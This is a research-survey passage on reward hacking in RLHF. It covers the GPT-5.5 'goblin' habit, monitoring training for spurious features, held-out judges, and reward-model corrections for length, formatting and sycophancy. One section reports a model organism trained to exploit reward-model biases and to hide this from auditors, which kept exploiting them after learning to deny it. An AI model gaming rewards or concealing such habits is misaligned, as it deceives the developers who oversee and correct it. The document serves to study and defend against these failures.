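OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creature words, and filtered out training data that contained them. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's developer prompt to suppress such mentions, which can hide the habit but doesn't change the weights.

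Less than a week after OpenAI's account, TidBITS's *ChatGPT's Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI's Fixes* (2026) described a long ChatGPT conversation about a presentation in which "formatting goblins" and a "filesystem goblin" suddenly appeared. Correcting the reward can help only models trained afterwards, so users may keep seeing a habit for some time after its cause is removed.

### What the published figures don't establish

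The 175% rise has no published baseline, so it could be a rise from four mentions per million responses to eleven, or from four per hundred to eleven.

The 76.2% figure is also hard to interpret because OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets. The smallest number that gives this percentage is 21, with 16 positive. If positive and negative results were equally likely, 16 or more of 21 independent datasets would still come out positive about 1.3% of the time. With hundreds of datasets, chance could be ruled out. OpenAI also doesn't give the size of the difference in reward.

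A rollout that mentions a goblin may be funnier or livelier than others for the same task, and the Nerdy reward was supposed to favour playfulness. Counterfactual pairs that swap "goblin" for "bug" would show whether the reward favours the word itself or the style around it. Some goblins may have been fine under the Nerdy prompt, but it is more clearly a fault that they became so frequent and spread to users who had not asked for them.

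The evidence for transfer is also suggestive, and OpenAI describes it that way. Transfer would produce parallel growth with and without the prompt, but so would a second cause acting on both, such as creature words in the fine-tuning data. OpenAI published no training run without the Nerdy reward, so we can't tell from its figures how much each route contributed.

Outside testers had little chance of working this out. *Goblin mode 24 hours later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports about an hour of short tests on models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 never mentioned a goblin in ten answers to an open question about fantasy and adventure, and the author thought human-feedback training was probably not the cause. But if a habit appears in 1% of answers, there is a 90% chance that it won't appear in a sample of ten, and a tester needs about 300 answers for a 95% chance of seeing it at least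 once. One-word questions about creatures are also a poor test for a habit of using them as metaphors in long conversations.

A policy's habit can also originate in the preferences of the human raters behind the reward. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) identified words that models trained on human feedback use considerably more than models without that training, and found that human evaluators preferred texts containing many of these words. A reward model that scores such texts highly may be predicting its raters' preferences correctly, in which case the developer has to decide whether those preferences are a good training target.

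### Tracking features by step and by prompt

OpenAI worked backwards from public traffic over several months, but a training team can collect most of the same evidence during a run. The basic record is the share of rollouts with each feature at each training step, broken down by system prompt. The team should also sample answers under prompts where the reward doesn't apply, since ordinary training logs won't contain those answers.

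A fixed list of features would have missed the model's habit of mentioning goblins, so it helps to add the words and phrases whose frequency has risen most since the starting model. *The goblins are the paperclips* points out that this habit was easy to catch because it involved a single noun. But detecting drift in how a model frames ambiguous questions, or in how confident it sounds, requires a classifier or a human reader.

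Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how quickly such habits develop. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO against an LLM judge that scored answers on a rubric, a list of criteria for each prompt. A second judge added half a point for one chosen feature, such as certain words or praise for the answer itself. Because they knew the bonus, they could track the score with and without it.

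Six of their eight runs developed reward hacking, starting between step 68 and step 478. In five of the six, use of the feature then rose by at least 40% within 100 steps, so a team that checks only every few hundred steps could miss the whole transition.

The step at which hacking began seemed to depend on how the feature related to successful answers early on. The researchers calculated an odds ratio for the first 60 steps, which is above 1 if the feature is more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones. The table shows the three instruction-following runs that developed hacking.

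| Rewarded feature | Early odds ratio | Hacking began at step |
|---|---|---|
| Specific words | 1.09 | 116 |
| A set output format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

The three healthcare runs that developed hacking followed the same order. Six runs are too few to establish a rule, but a plausible explanation is that training reinforces a feature that accompanies good answers before the policy exploits the bonus. Harmless-looking features that are common in successful rollouts are therefore worth monitoring early in training.

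### Comparing rewards within tasks and length bins

Once a feature starts to spread, the next step is OpenAI's comparison. For each part of the reward, a team can calculate

$$U_k=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\Big(\bar r_k(x,\text{with})-\bar r_k(x,\text{without})\Big)$$

where $X$ is the set of prompts that have rollouts both with and without the feature, and $\bar r_k$ is the average score from reward $k$ for each kind. GRPO already samples several rollouts per prompt, so the data exist. The rewards have to be logged separately, because a total score can hide which one favours the feature.

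Comparing rollouts with and without a rare feature takes a lot of data. If one rollout in 1,000 contains a word and each prompt has 16 rollouts, only about 160 of 10,000 prompts will have a rollout with the word. Once the word appears in every rollout, there are none without it to compare against, so saved rollouts from the middle of the run are often the most useful.

Length can distort the comparison because a longer answer has more chances to contain any given word. Suppose rollouts with "goblin" average 500 tokens, those without it average 300, and the reward adds 0.002 points per token. The word then appears to add 0.4 points even if it has no effect on the reward. Singhal and colleagues compared outputs within 20-token length bins to measure reward gains unrelated to length. Doing the same here reduces the false effect to less than 0.04 points. If the difference disappears within bins,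 the team should look for a length bias instead.

### A judge that training never optimises against

Feature counts reveal only the habits that someone thought to count. A held-out judge, which scores answers without contributing to the reward, can show that something is wrong before anyone knows what it is. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on medical questions, using the inexpensive GPT-4o mini to grade answers against rubrics. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the same answers to HealthBench-Hard, a set of difficult health questions outside the training data.

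Both scores rose at first. The held-out score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept climbing to 72%. By the stronger judge's grading, the policy was worse at step 600 than at step 240. On science questions, the held-out score fell about 22 points from its peak.

Yang and colleagues look for the two curves moving apart and don't interpret the size of the gap, because a training judge that was only lenient would score higher than the stronger judge by a constant amount. That constant difference couldn't make one curve fall while the other rises. They acknowledge that the stronger judge's errors might change as the policy changes, so they also examine which criteria the training judge wrongly accepted.

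*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a training judge with a panel used only for evaluation. Both use the same prompts and rubrics, so the paper argues that any gap between their scores must come from the judge. But the comparison can't expose a bad rubric, because if a criterion rewards padding, the judge and the panel will both give credit for it.

A held-out judge cannot reveal a bias that it shares with the reward. When Wang and colleagues trained a model with the self-praise bonus, it scored 23.7 on an instruction-following test, compared with 33.3 for the model trained without a bonus. But the self-praising model scored higher on Arena-Hard, at 10.5 against 8.5. The researchers suspect that the benchmark's LLM judge favoured the same patterns as the bonus.

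The judge also has to stay held out. Choosing the best of many checkpoints by the judge's score is a mild form of the best-of-$n$ selection that Gao and colleagues studied, and repeating it will favour policies that benefit from the judge's errors. Using a separate judge for the final evaluation avoids this.

### Habits that no reward example taught

Tracing a habit to a particular reward assumes that training rewarded that habit, which Anthropic's work on a deliberately flawed model suggests isn't always true. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model to exploit reward model biases and hide that it was doing so, then had four teams investigate it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt the model with Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025).

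The researchers first trained the model on synthetic documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, even when chocolate doesn't suit the dish. They then used Direct Preference Optimization to train it to prefer answers that exploited more of the biases, whereas the original study had used supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In the replication, a language model counted the exploited biases, so no real reward model was involved. The researchers filtered five biases out of the preference data, but the trained model exploited those as well.

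Comparing the training answers would reveal no reward for the five habits, because the filter was meant to remove every example of them. The model seems to have learned something closer to "do what reward models are said to like" than a list of separate tricks. But it had read about all five beforehand, so this doesn't show that a policy will discover biases nobody has described to it. The evidence is weaker for biases that the researchers introduced only in the prompt. The Llama model exploited these slightly more when the text attributed them to a reward model rather than to someone else, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped. In a version built on Anthropic's Haiku, that difference grew by 11 percentage points over training.

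The training method mattered too. Supervised fine-tuning on the high-scoring answers increased exploitation of the trained biases but reduced it for the five held-out ones. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that their filter may have left in some answers that could have shown a held-out bias but didn't, which would have taught the model not to use it. The filter may therefore partly explain the difference between the two methods.

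Asking the model about its habits cannot replace these checks. Before the final stage of training, the Llama model often admitted to exploiting reward model biases when an automated questioner pressed it. The final stage trained it to conceal this, and its rate of admission fell to nearly zero, but it still exploited the biases.

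## Correcting the reward model

Once an audit has found a spurious feature, a developer can try to stop the reward model from rewarding it by changing the preference data, the architecture, the scores or the network's internal activations. Researchers often test these corrections only by having the model rank fixed pairs of answers. Best-of-$n$ selection is a harder test because the model must choose among many answers to the same prompt. Policy training is harder still because the answers change in response to the corrected score.

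### Changing the preference data

Singhal and colleagues' length balancing, described earlier, discards pairs until longer and shorter answers are preferred equally often. Counterfactual augmentation adds pairs instead. Bharadwaj and colleagues took Skywork pairs in which neither answer had the targeted feature, such as jargon, and used GPT-4o to rewrite the rejected answer to include it. In each new pair, the original preferred answer is still labelled as better than the rewritten one. They mixed in ordinary pairs from Chatbot Arena and fine-tuned the reward models on the result.

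Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with almost no change on RewardBench. Most of the improvement came from vagueness, where miscalibration fell by 22.8 points, and jargon, where it fell by 17.1. It fell by only 3.4 points for length, and it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy.

Bharadwaj and colleagues blame overcorrection for both increases, because the original reward models hadn't favoured either feature more often than people did. The answer with the feature loses in every new pair, so the data contains no examples in which a list helps. Pairs in which people preferred the list would provide those examples.

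The new pairs are also less useful than they seem for teaching a reward model about jargon, because GPT-4o rewrote answers that had already lost in the original comparison. The model can often rank such a pair correctly from the original difference in quality alone. The training signal is strongest where the jargon had been enough to reverse the ranking. All these results come from static pairs, and the study did not train a policy on the corrected scores.

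### Giving length its own output

*ODIN*, from 2024, changed the architecture. Its reward model has two linear outputs, or heads, on top of one shared network. One head scores quality, $r_Q$, and the other absorbs length, $r_L$. Training minimises

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)+\lambda_L\big(|\rho(r_Q,L)|-\rho(r_L,L)\big)+\lambda_O\,|W_QW_L^{\top}|, \qquad r=r_Q+r_L$$

where $L$ is answer length, $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation across a batch, and $W_Q$ and $W_L$ are the weights of the two heads. The first term is the usual ranking loss, applied to the sum of the heads. The second pushes the quality head's correlation with length towards zero and the length head's towards one, and the loss includes it once for preferred answers and once for rejected ones. The third makes the two sets of weights perpendicular. Setting $W_Q$ to zero would satisfy both extra terms, so the developers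 normalise the weights to rule that out. They then discard the length head before reinforcement learning.

*ODIN* nearly eliminated the correlation between reward and length (Kendall's $\tau$, a rank correlation, fell from 0.42 to 0.01), while accuracy on test pairs fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. But that correlation pools answers to different prompts. When human raters preferred the shorter answer, *ODIN*'s reward model agreed only 45.4% of the time, up from 39.3% for the ordinary reward model. The accuracies imply that it chose the longer answer in about 73% of pairs, compared with 78% for the ordinary model and 66% for the raters. Much of the preference for length therefore remained within pairs, and GRPO would still reinforce it because it compares answers to the same prompt.

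*ODIN* was tested in policy training with PPO and ReMax, a simpler algorithm without a value network. The developers trained policies under many settings and compared the best GPT-4 scores at each answer length. At 210 tokens and above, *ODIN*'s policies beat those trained on the ordinary reward model, even though the developers tried more settings for the ordinary model, including reward clipping and length penalties. Eight college students also preferred *ODIN*'s answers when lengths were similar.

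### Fitting the length curve

*ODIN*'s correlation term looks for a straight-line relation, and the real one may bend. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, first train an ordinary reward model and let it become biased. A small second network then sees only the length of each answer and predicts the reward, $\hat r$, by minimising

$$-|\rho(r,\hat r)|+(r-\hat r)^2$$

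The method, called FiMi-RM, then trains the reward model again on the ranking loss plus $|\rho(r,\hat r)|$, which penalises any correlation with the predicted curve. Training alternates between the two networks every eight steps, so the curve is updated as the bias changes.

On short dialogue data, the fitted reward rose almost linearly up to 100 tokens, more slowly up to 200, and had no clear trend after that. A length penalty that subtracts a fixed amount per token would therefore penalize the longest answers too much.

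The table compares three reward models built on Qwen2.5-7B. The last column can be calculated from the other two and the make-up of the test set, where human raters preferred the longer answer in 59% of pairs with unequal lengths.

| Reward model | Correct when the preferred answer is longer | Correct when it is shorter | Picks the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.1% | 58.7% | 64% |
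| ODIN | 78.7% | 60.0% | 63% |
| FiMi-RM | 71.2% | 67.4% | 55% |

FiMi-RM removed far more of the length bias than ODIN did. It may have overcorrected slightly, since it picks the longer answer less often than people do. Its overall accuracy fell from 70.8% to 69.0%.

The correction still helped downstream. When each reward model was used to pick the best of eight answers, FiMi-RM raised the length-controlled win rate over the starting model from 70.3% to 72.8%, and the chosen answers shrank from 170 tokens to 146. Zhao and colleagues also relabelled a preference dataset with each reward model and trained policies on it with Direct Preference Optimization. The win rate rose from 68.1% to 70.2%, and answers shrank from 180 tokens to 140. They did not run PPO because of the resources it requires, so they did not test whether a policy that samples new answers during training would exploit any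 bias the curve had missed.

### Letting the prompt decide how much length counts

Some questions deserve long answers, and a reward model that ignores length can't give credit for that. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, keep *ODIN*'s two heads and add a third that reads the prompt:

$$r(x,y)=r_Q(x,y)+p(x)\,r_L(x,y)$$

Here $p(x)$ sets how much the length score counts for prompt $x$. The method is called Adaptive Length Bias Mitigation (ALBM). Vicuna-7B was trained with PPO against four reward models built on WebGPT data, and GPT-4o compared the resulting policies with the one trained on the ordinary reward model. The starting model's responses averaged 198 tokens.

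| Reward model | Accuracy on pairs | Policy's average length | Wins, ties, losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 261 | n/a |
| Length-balanced data | 59.1% | 125 | 25%, 30%, 45% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 206 | 28%, 41%, 31% |
| ALBM | 63.2% | 228 | 37%, 35%, 28% |

Balancing the data overcorrected badly. The policy's answers became much shorter than the starting model's, and it lost 56% of comparisons on questions where length mattered. ODIN won 26% and lost 40% on those questions, but won 30% and lost 22% on the others. ALBM won more comparisons than it lost on both kinds of question.

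Two things weaken the case for ALBM. It produced the longest answers of the three corrected policies, and the comparison didn't adjust for any bias GPT-4o has toward longer answers. Bu and colleagues also sorted their data by the relative lengths of the preferred and rejected answers, which is a poor guide to whether a question needed detail. In a separate check across forum categories, though, ALBM's reliance on length matched human preferences more closely than ODIN's did.

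The method might also lose its main advantage under GRPO, which would cancel the size of $p(x)$ among equally good answers, just as it cancels the size of a length bias. Training would then favour long answers as strongly on a prompt that calls for slightly more length as on one that calls for an essay.

### Removing a direction from the activations

The methods so far require training. Fein and colleagues edit a finished reward model instead. Just before producing its score, the network represents the prompt and answer as a list of numbers, the activation $h$. A linear reward head then computes the score $r=w\cdot h+b$, where $w$ is the head's weights and $b$ is a constant.

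To find the direction in which a feature moves $h$, they average the activations of answers with the feature, subtract the average for answers without it, and scale the result to length one:

$$p=\frac{\bar h^{+}-\bar h^{-}}{\lVert \bar h^{+}-\bar h^{-}\rVert}$$

For length, the two sets are the verbose and concise correct solutions from their mathematics test. The corrected activation should have no component along $p$ and otherwise stay as close to $h$ as possible. The closest such point is the perpendicular projection:

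$$h'=h-(p\cdot h)\,p$$

Substituting this into the reward gives

$$r'=w\cdot h'+b=\big(w-(w\cdot p)\,p\big)\cdot h+b$$

so editing the activation is the same as editing the head's weights. Two answers whose activations differ only along $p$ now get equal scores.

For example, suppose each answer is represented by two numbers. Concise solutions average $(1,1)$ and verbose ones average $(4,5)$. The difference is $(3,4)$, which has length 5, so $p=(0.6,\,0.8)$. The head's weights are $w=(2,1)$, with $b=0$. Since $w\cdot p=2$, the new weights are $(2,1)-2\,(0.6,\,0.8)=(0.8,\,-0.6)$.

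| Answer | Activation | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, concise | (2, 1) | 5 | 1.0 |
| Wrong, verbose | (1, 4) | 6 | −1.6 |

The correct answer now gets the higher score. But suppose the first number tracks correctness, and verbose solutions raise it a little because they show more working. A one-point rise in that number used to add 2 to the score and now adds only 0.8, so the edit has removed some of the reward for being correct. The second number used to add to the score and now subtracts from it, so a policy whose padding raises only that number would be penalised for length, which is overcorrection.

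### Which biases gave way

The projection reduced both the DeBERTa model's bias toward long answers and the newer models' bias against verbose ones. It also reduced the penalty for hedging. After the edit, every model scored direct answers higher on questions it ranked correctly and hedged answers higher on those it got wrong. Position bias shrank for three of the five models. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% with all three edits applied together.

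Partial removal sometimes works better than full removal. Fein and colleagues measured the correlation between each reward model's preferred confidence label (low, medium or high) and whether it had ranked the answers correctly. Removing the confidence directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. Subtracting only half the component along those directions left Skywork-Llama-8B at 0.35.

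Sycophancy was hard to correct. On questions the models could answer by themselves, they sided with a user's wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time. Removing a direction for agreement couldn't reduce this without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other losses. This may be because, as in the two-number example, agreement and correctness point in nearly the same direction, so a projection removes both. Fein and colleagues argue that the signal for resemblance to a particular model's writing style has too many sources, which vary from prompt to prompt, for one direction to capture.

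They tested the length correction in best-of-64 selection but not in policy training. On chat prompts, the average strength of the correlation between length and reward within a prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04, and the length-controlled win rate improved for four of the five models. On mathematics, accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. They built new directions from chat prompts for the chat test, so a developer should probably build new directions for each type of task.

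### Sparse features and edits chosen for each dataset

A single averaged direction can mix several features. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to separate them. They compared 500 answers with Markdown formatting to the same answers without it, and looked for components that responded strongly and consistently to the formatting. They set the top ten components to zero in the network's early layers and rebuilt the activations from the rest.

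Across six reward models, average accuracy on RM-Bench's Hard comparisons, where the wrong answer has the fancier style, rose from 46.2% to 53.5%. It fell from 88.1% to 83.0% on Easy and from 74.2% to 73.1% on Normal. Some of the loss on Easy is welcome, because style had been helping the models choose the right answer. The gap between Easy and Hard shrank from about 42 points to about 30, so most of the bias remains.

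Sun and colleagues conclude that this kind of correction requires sparse components, because subtracting the average formatting difference severely reduced accuracy. Their comparison doesn't establish that, because they subtracted the same vector from every answer, formatted or not, whereas Fein and colleagues' projection subtracts more from answers that have more of the feature. In one Skywork model, subtracting the same vector gave 20.8% accuracy on Easy and 81.5% on Hard, which looks like a reversed preference for formatting.

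SteerRM can overcorrect too. When Sun and colleagues applied the components found in that Skywork model to AllenAI's Tulu reward model, Hard accuracy rose from 33.9% to 62.3%, but Easy accuracy fell from 91.9% to 54.2% and the overall average fell from 66.5% to 60.0%. All of these tests used static pairs.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, choose the edits separately for each dataset. They train an encoder to detect named features such as length, confidence and sycophancy, and find the direction $C_a$ in which activations vary with feature $a$. They then change the head's weights to

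$$w_a=w-\lambda_a\,\frac{w\cdot C_a}{C_a\cdot C_a}\,C_a$$

When $\lambda_a=1$, this is Fein and colleagues' projection with a different way of finding the direction. The method sets each feature's strength to the value that changes scores most while keeping the loss of accuracy within a set limit. For a new dataset, it ranks features by how strongly the reward varies with them and how much each edit would change the scores. This ranking requires answers and rewards, but no preference labels.

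Combining several edits raised average accuracy across five reward models from 52.5% to 60.8% on RM-Bench's Hard comparisons. On a set of Chatbot Arena pairs in which style and human preference conflict, average accuracy rose from 32.8% to 50.8%, about chance level.

In *BiasReducer*, Liu and colleagues also used GRPO to train one policy against the original RM-Mistral-7B and another against the edited version. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the answers.

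| Policy and reward | Quality (1–10) | Verbosity | Sycophancy | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| Original reward model | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| Edited reward model | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B before training | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| Original reward model | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| Edited reward model | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

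The correction still worked after training here. Most of the growth in length disappeared, and quality was higher for one policy and unchanged for the other. RM-Mistral-7B was a favourable case because the edits had improved it more than any other reward model on two of the three benchmarks. The fall in sycophancy doesn't contradict Fein and colleagues, because a general sycophancy rating doesn't measure whether the policy still agrees with users who are right.

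### When another feature takes over

Penalising one feature of a policy's responses can strengthen another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Reward Bias Substitution* by adding a length penalty when training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against Skywork-Llama-8B. They used four random seeds at each penalty strength. As the penalty rose from zero to 8 points per 100 tokens, average length fell from 204 tokens to 170. But the policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change, so a developer who checked only that and length would have missed the problem.

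Hedges take up words, so a penalty on length discourages them. The optimal policy for a KL-penalised reward shows how this can happen even when the reward for confidence stays the same. Suppose length and confidence are normally distributed in the starting policy's answers, with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and the reward gives them weights $g$. Training then shifts their averages by

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,\Sigma g$$

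In an example with $\beta=1$ and variances of 1, length and confidence have a correlation of −0.5 and weights of 1 and 0.6 respectively. Training raises length by $1-0.5\times0.6=0.7$ and confidence by $0.6-0.5\times1=0.1$. If a correction removes the weight on length, training instead lowers length by 0.3 and raises confidence by 0.6, because the preference for long answers no longer holds confidence down.

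If the correlation were +0.5, the same correction would reduce the rise in confidence from 1.1 to 0.6. The correlation depends on the policy's answers, so testing the reward model on a separate set of answers can't show which case applies. Lamparth and colleagues prove more generally that identical results on a fixed set of answers are compatible with a successful correction, the replacement of one bias with another, or a loss of real quality, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer.

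A correction can also fail on the feature it targets. Lamparth and colleagues retested an earlier method that estimates a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracts it. When answers to all prompts were pooled, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037 across five reward models. Among answers to the same prompt, however, all four newer models ended up giving higher scores to shorter chat answers, and in three of them this bias was larger than the original length bias, whichever direction that had been in. One model also lost 3.6 points of accuracy in best-of-$n$ selection on mathematics.

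They recommend testing a corrected reward model with best-of-$n$ or a short training run, on at least two different starting policies, and tracking length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness. *BiasReducer*'s GRPO test uses two policies and tracks most of these features, but its ratings don't include confidence, the feature that changed in Lamparth and colleagues' runs.

### Correcting the reward model or adding a penalty

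When a program can count a feature, a penalty can have the same effect as correcting the reward model. For example, subtracting a fixed amount per token affects training in the same way whether it happens inside the reward model or afterwards. A penalty is easier to add, works with any reward model and can change during a run. Correcting the reward model makes more sense for features such as hedging or answer position, which are hard to penalise with a formula. The correction can also account for the prompt, as in ALBM.

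*ODIN* directly compares its corrected reward model with a fixed penalty per token. Under both PPO and ReMax, the penalty improved the scores GPT-4 gave to answers of a given length, but the corrected reward model improved them more. The paper reports fewer experiments with the penalty, though it keeps the other training settings the same.

GRPO makes partial corrections less effective because it divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. When the answers in a group are equally good, this division cancels out the size of any length bias. A correction that removes 99% of the bias would therefore change nothing for that group, and one that removes 101% would favour short answers as strongly as the original bias favoured long ones. A penalty meant to offset the bias exactly has the same problem. Both approaches should work better without the division.

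A length penalty is still useful after the reward model has been corrected. Corrections depend on new answers resembling the ones used to fit them, and FiMi-RM's curve shows no clear trend beyond 200 tokens. If a policy starts writing answers of 2,000 tokens, the corrected score may fail, but a simple upper limit on length will still work.
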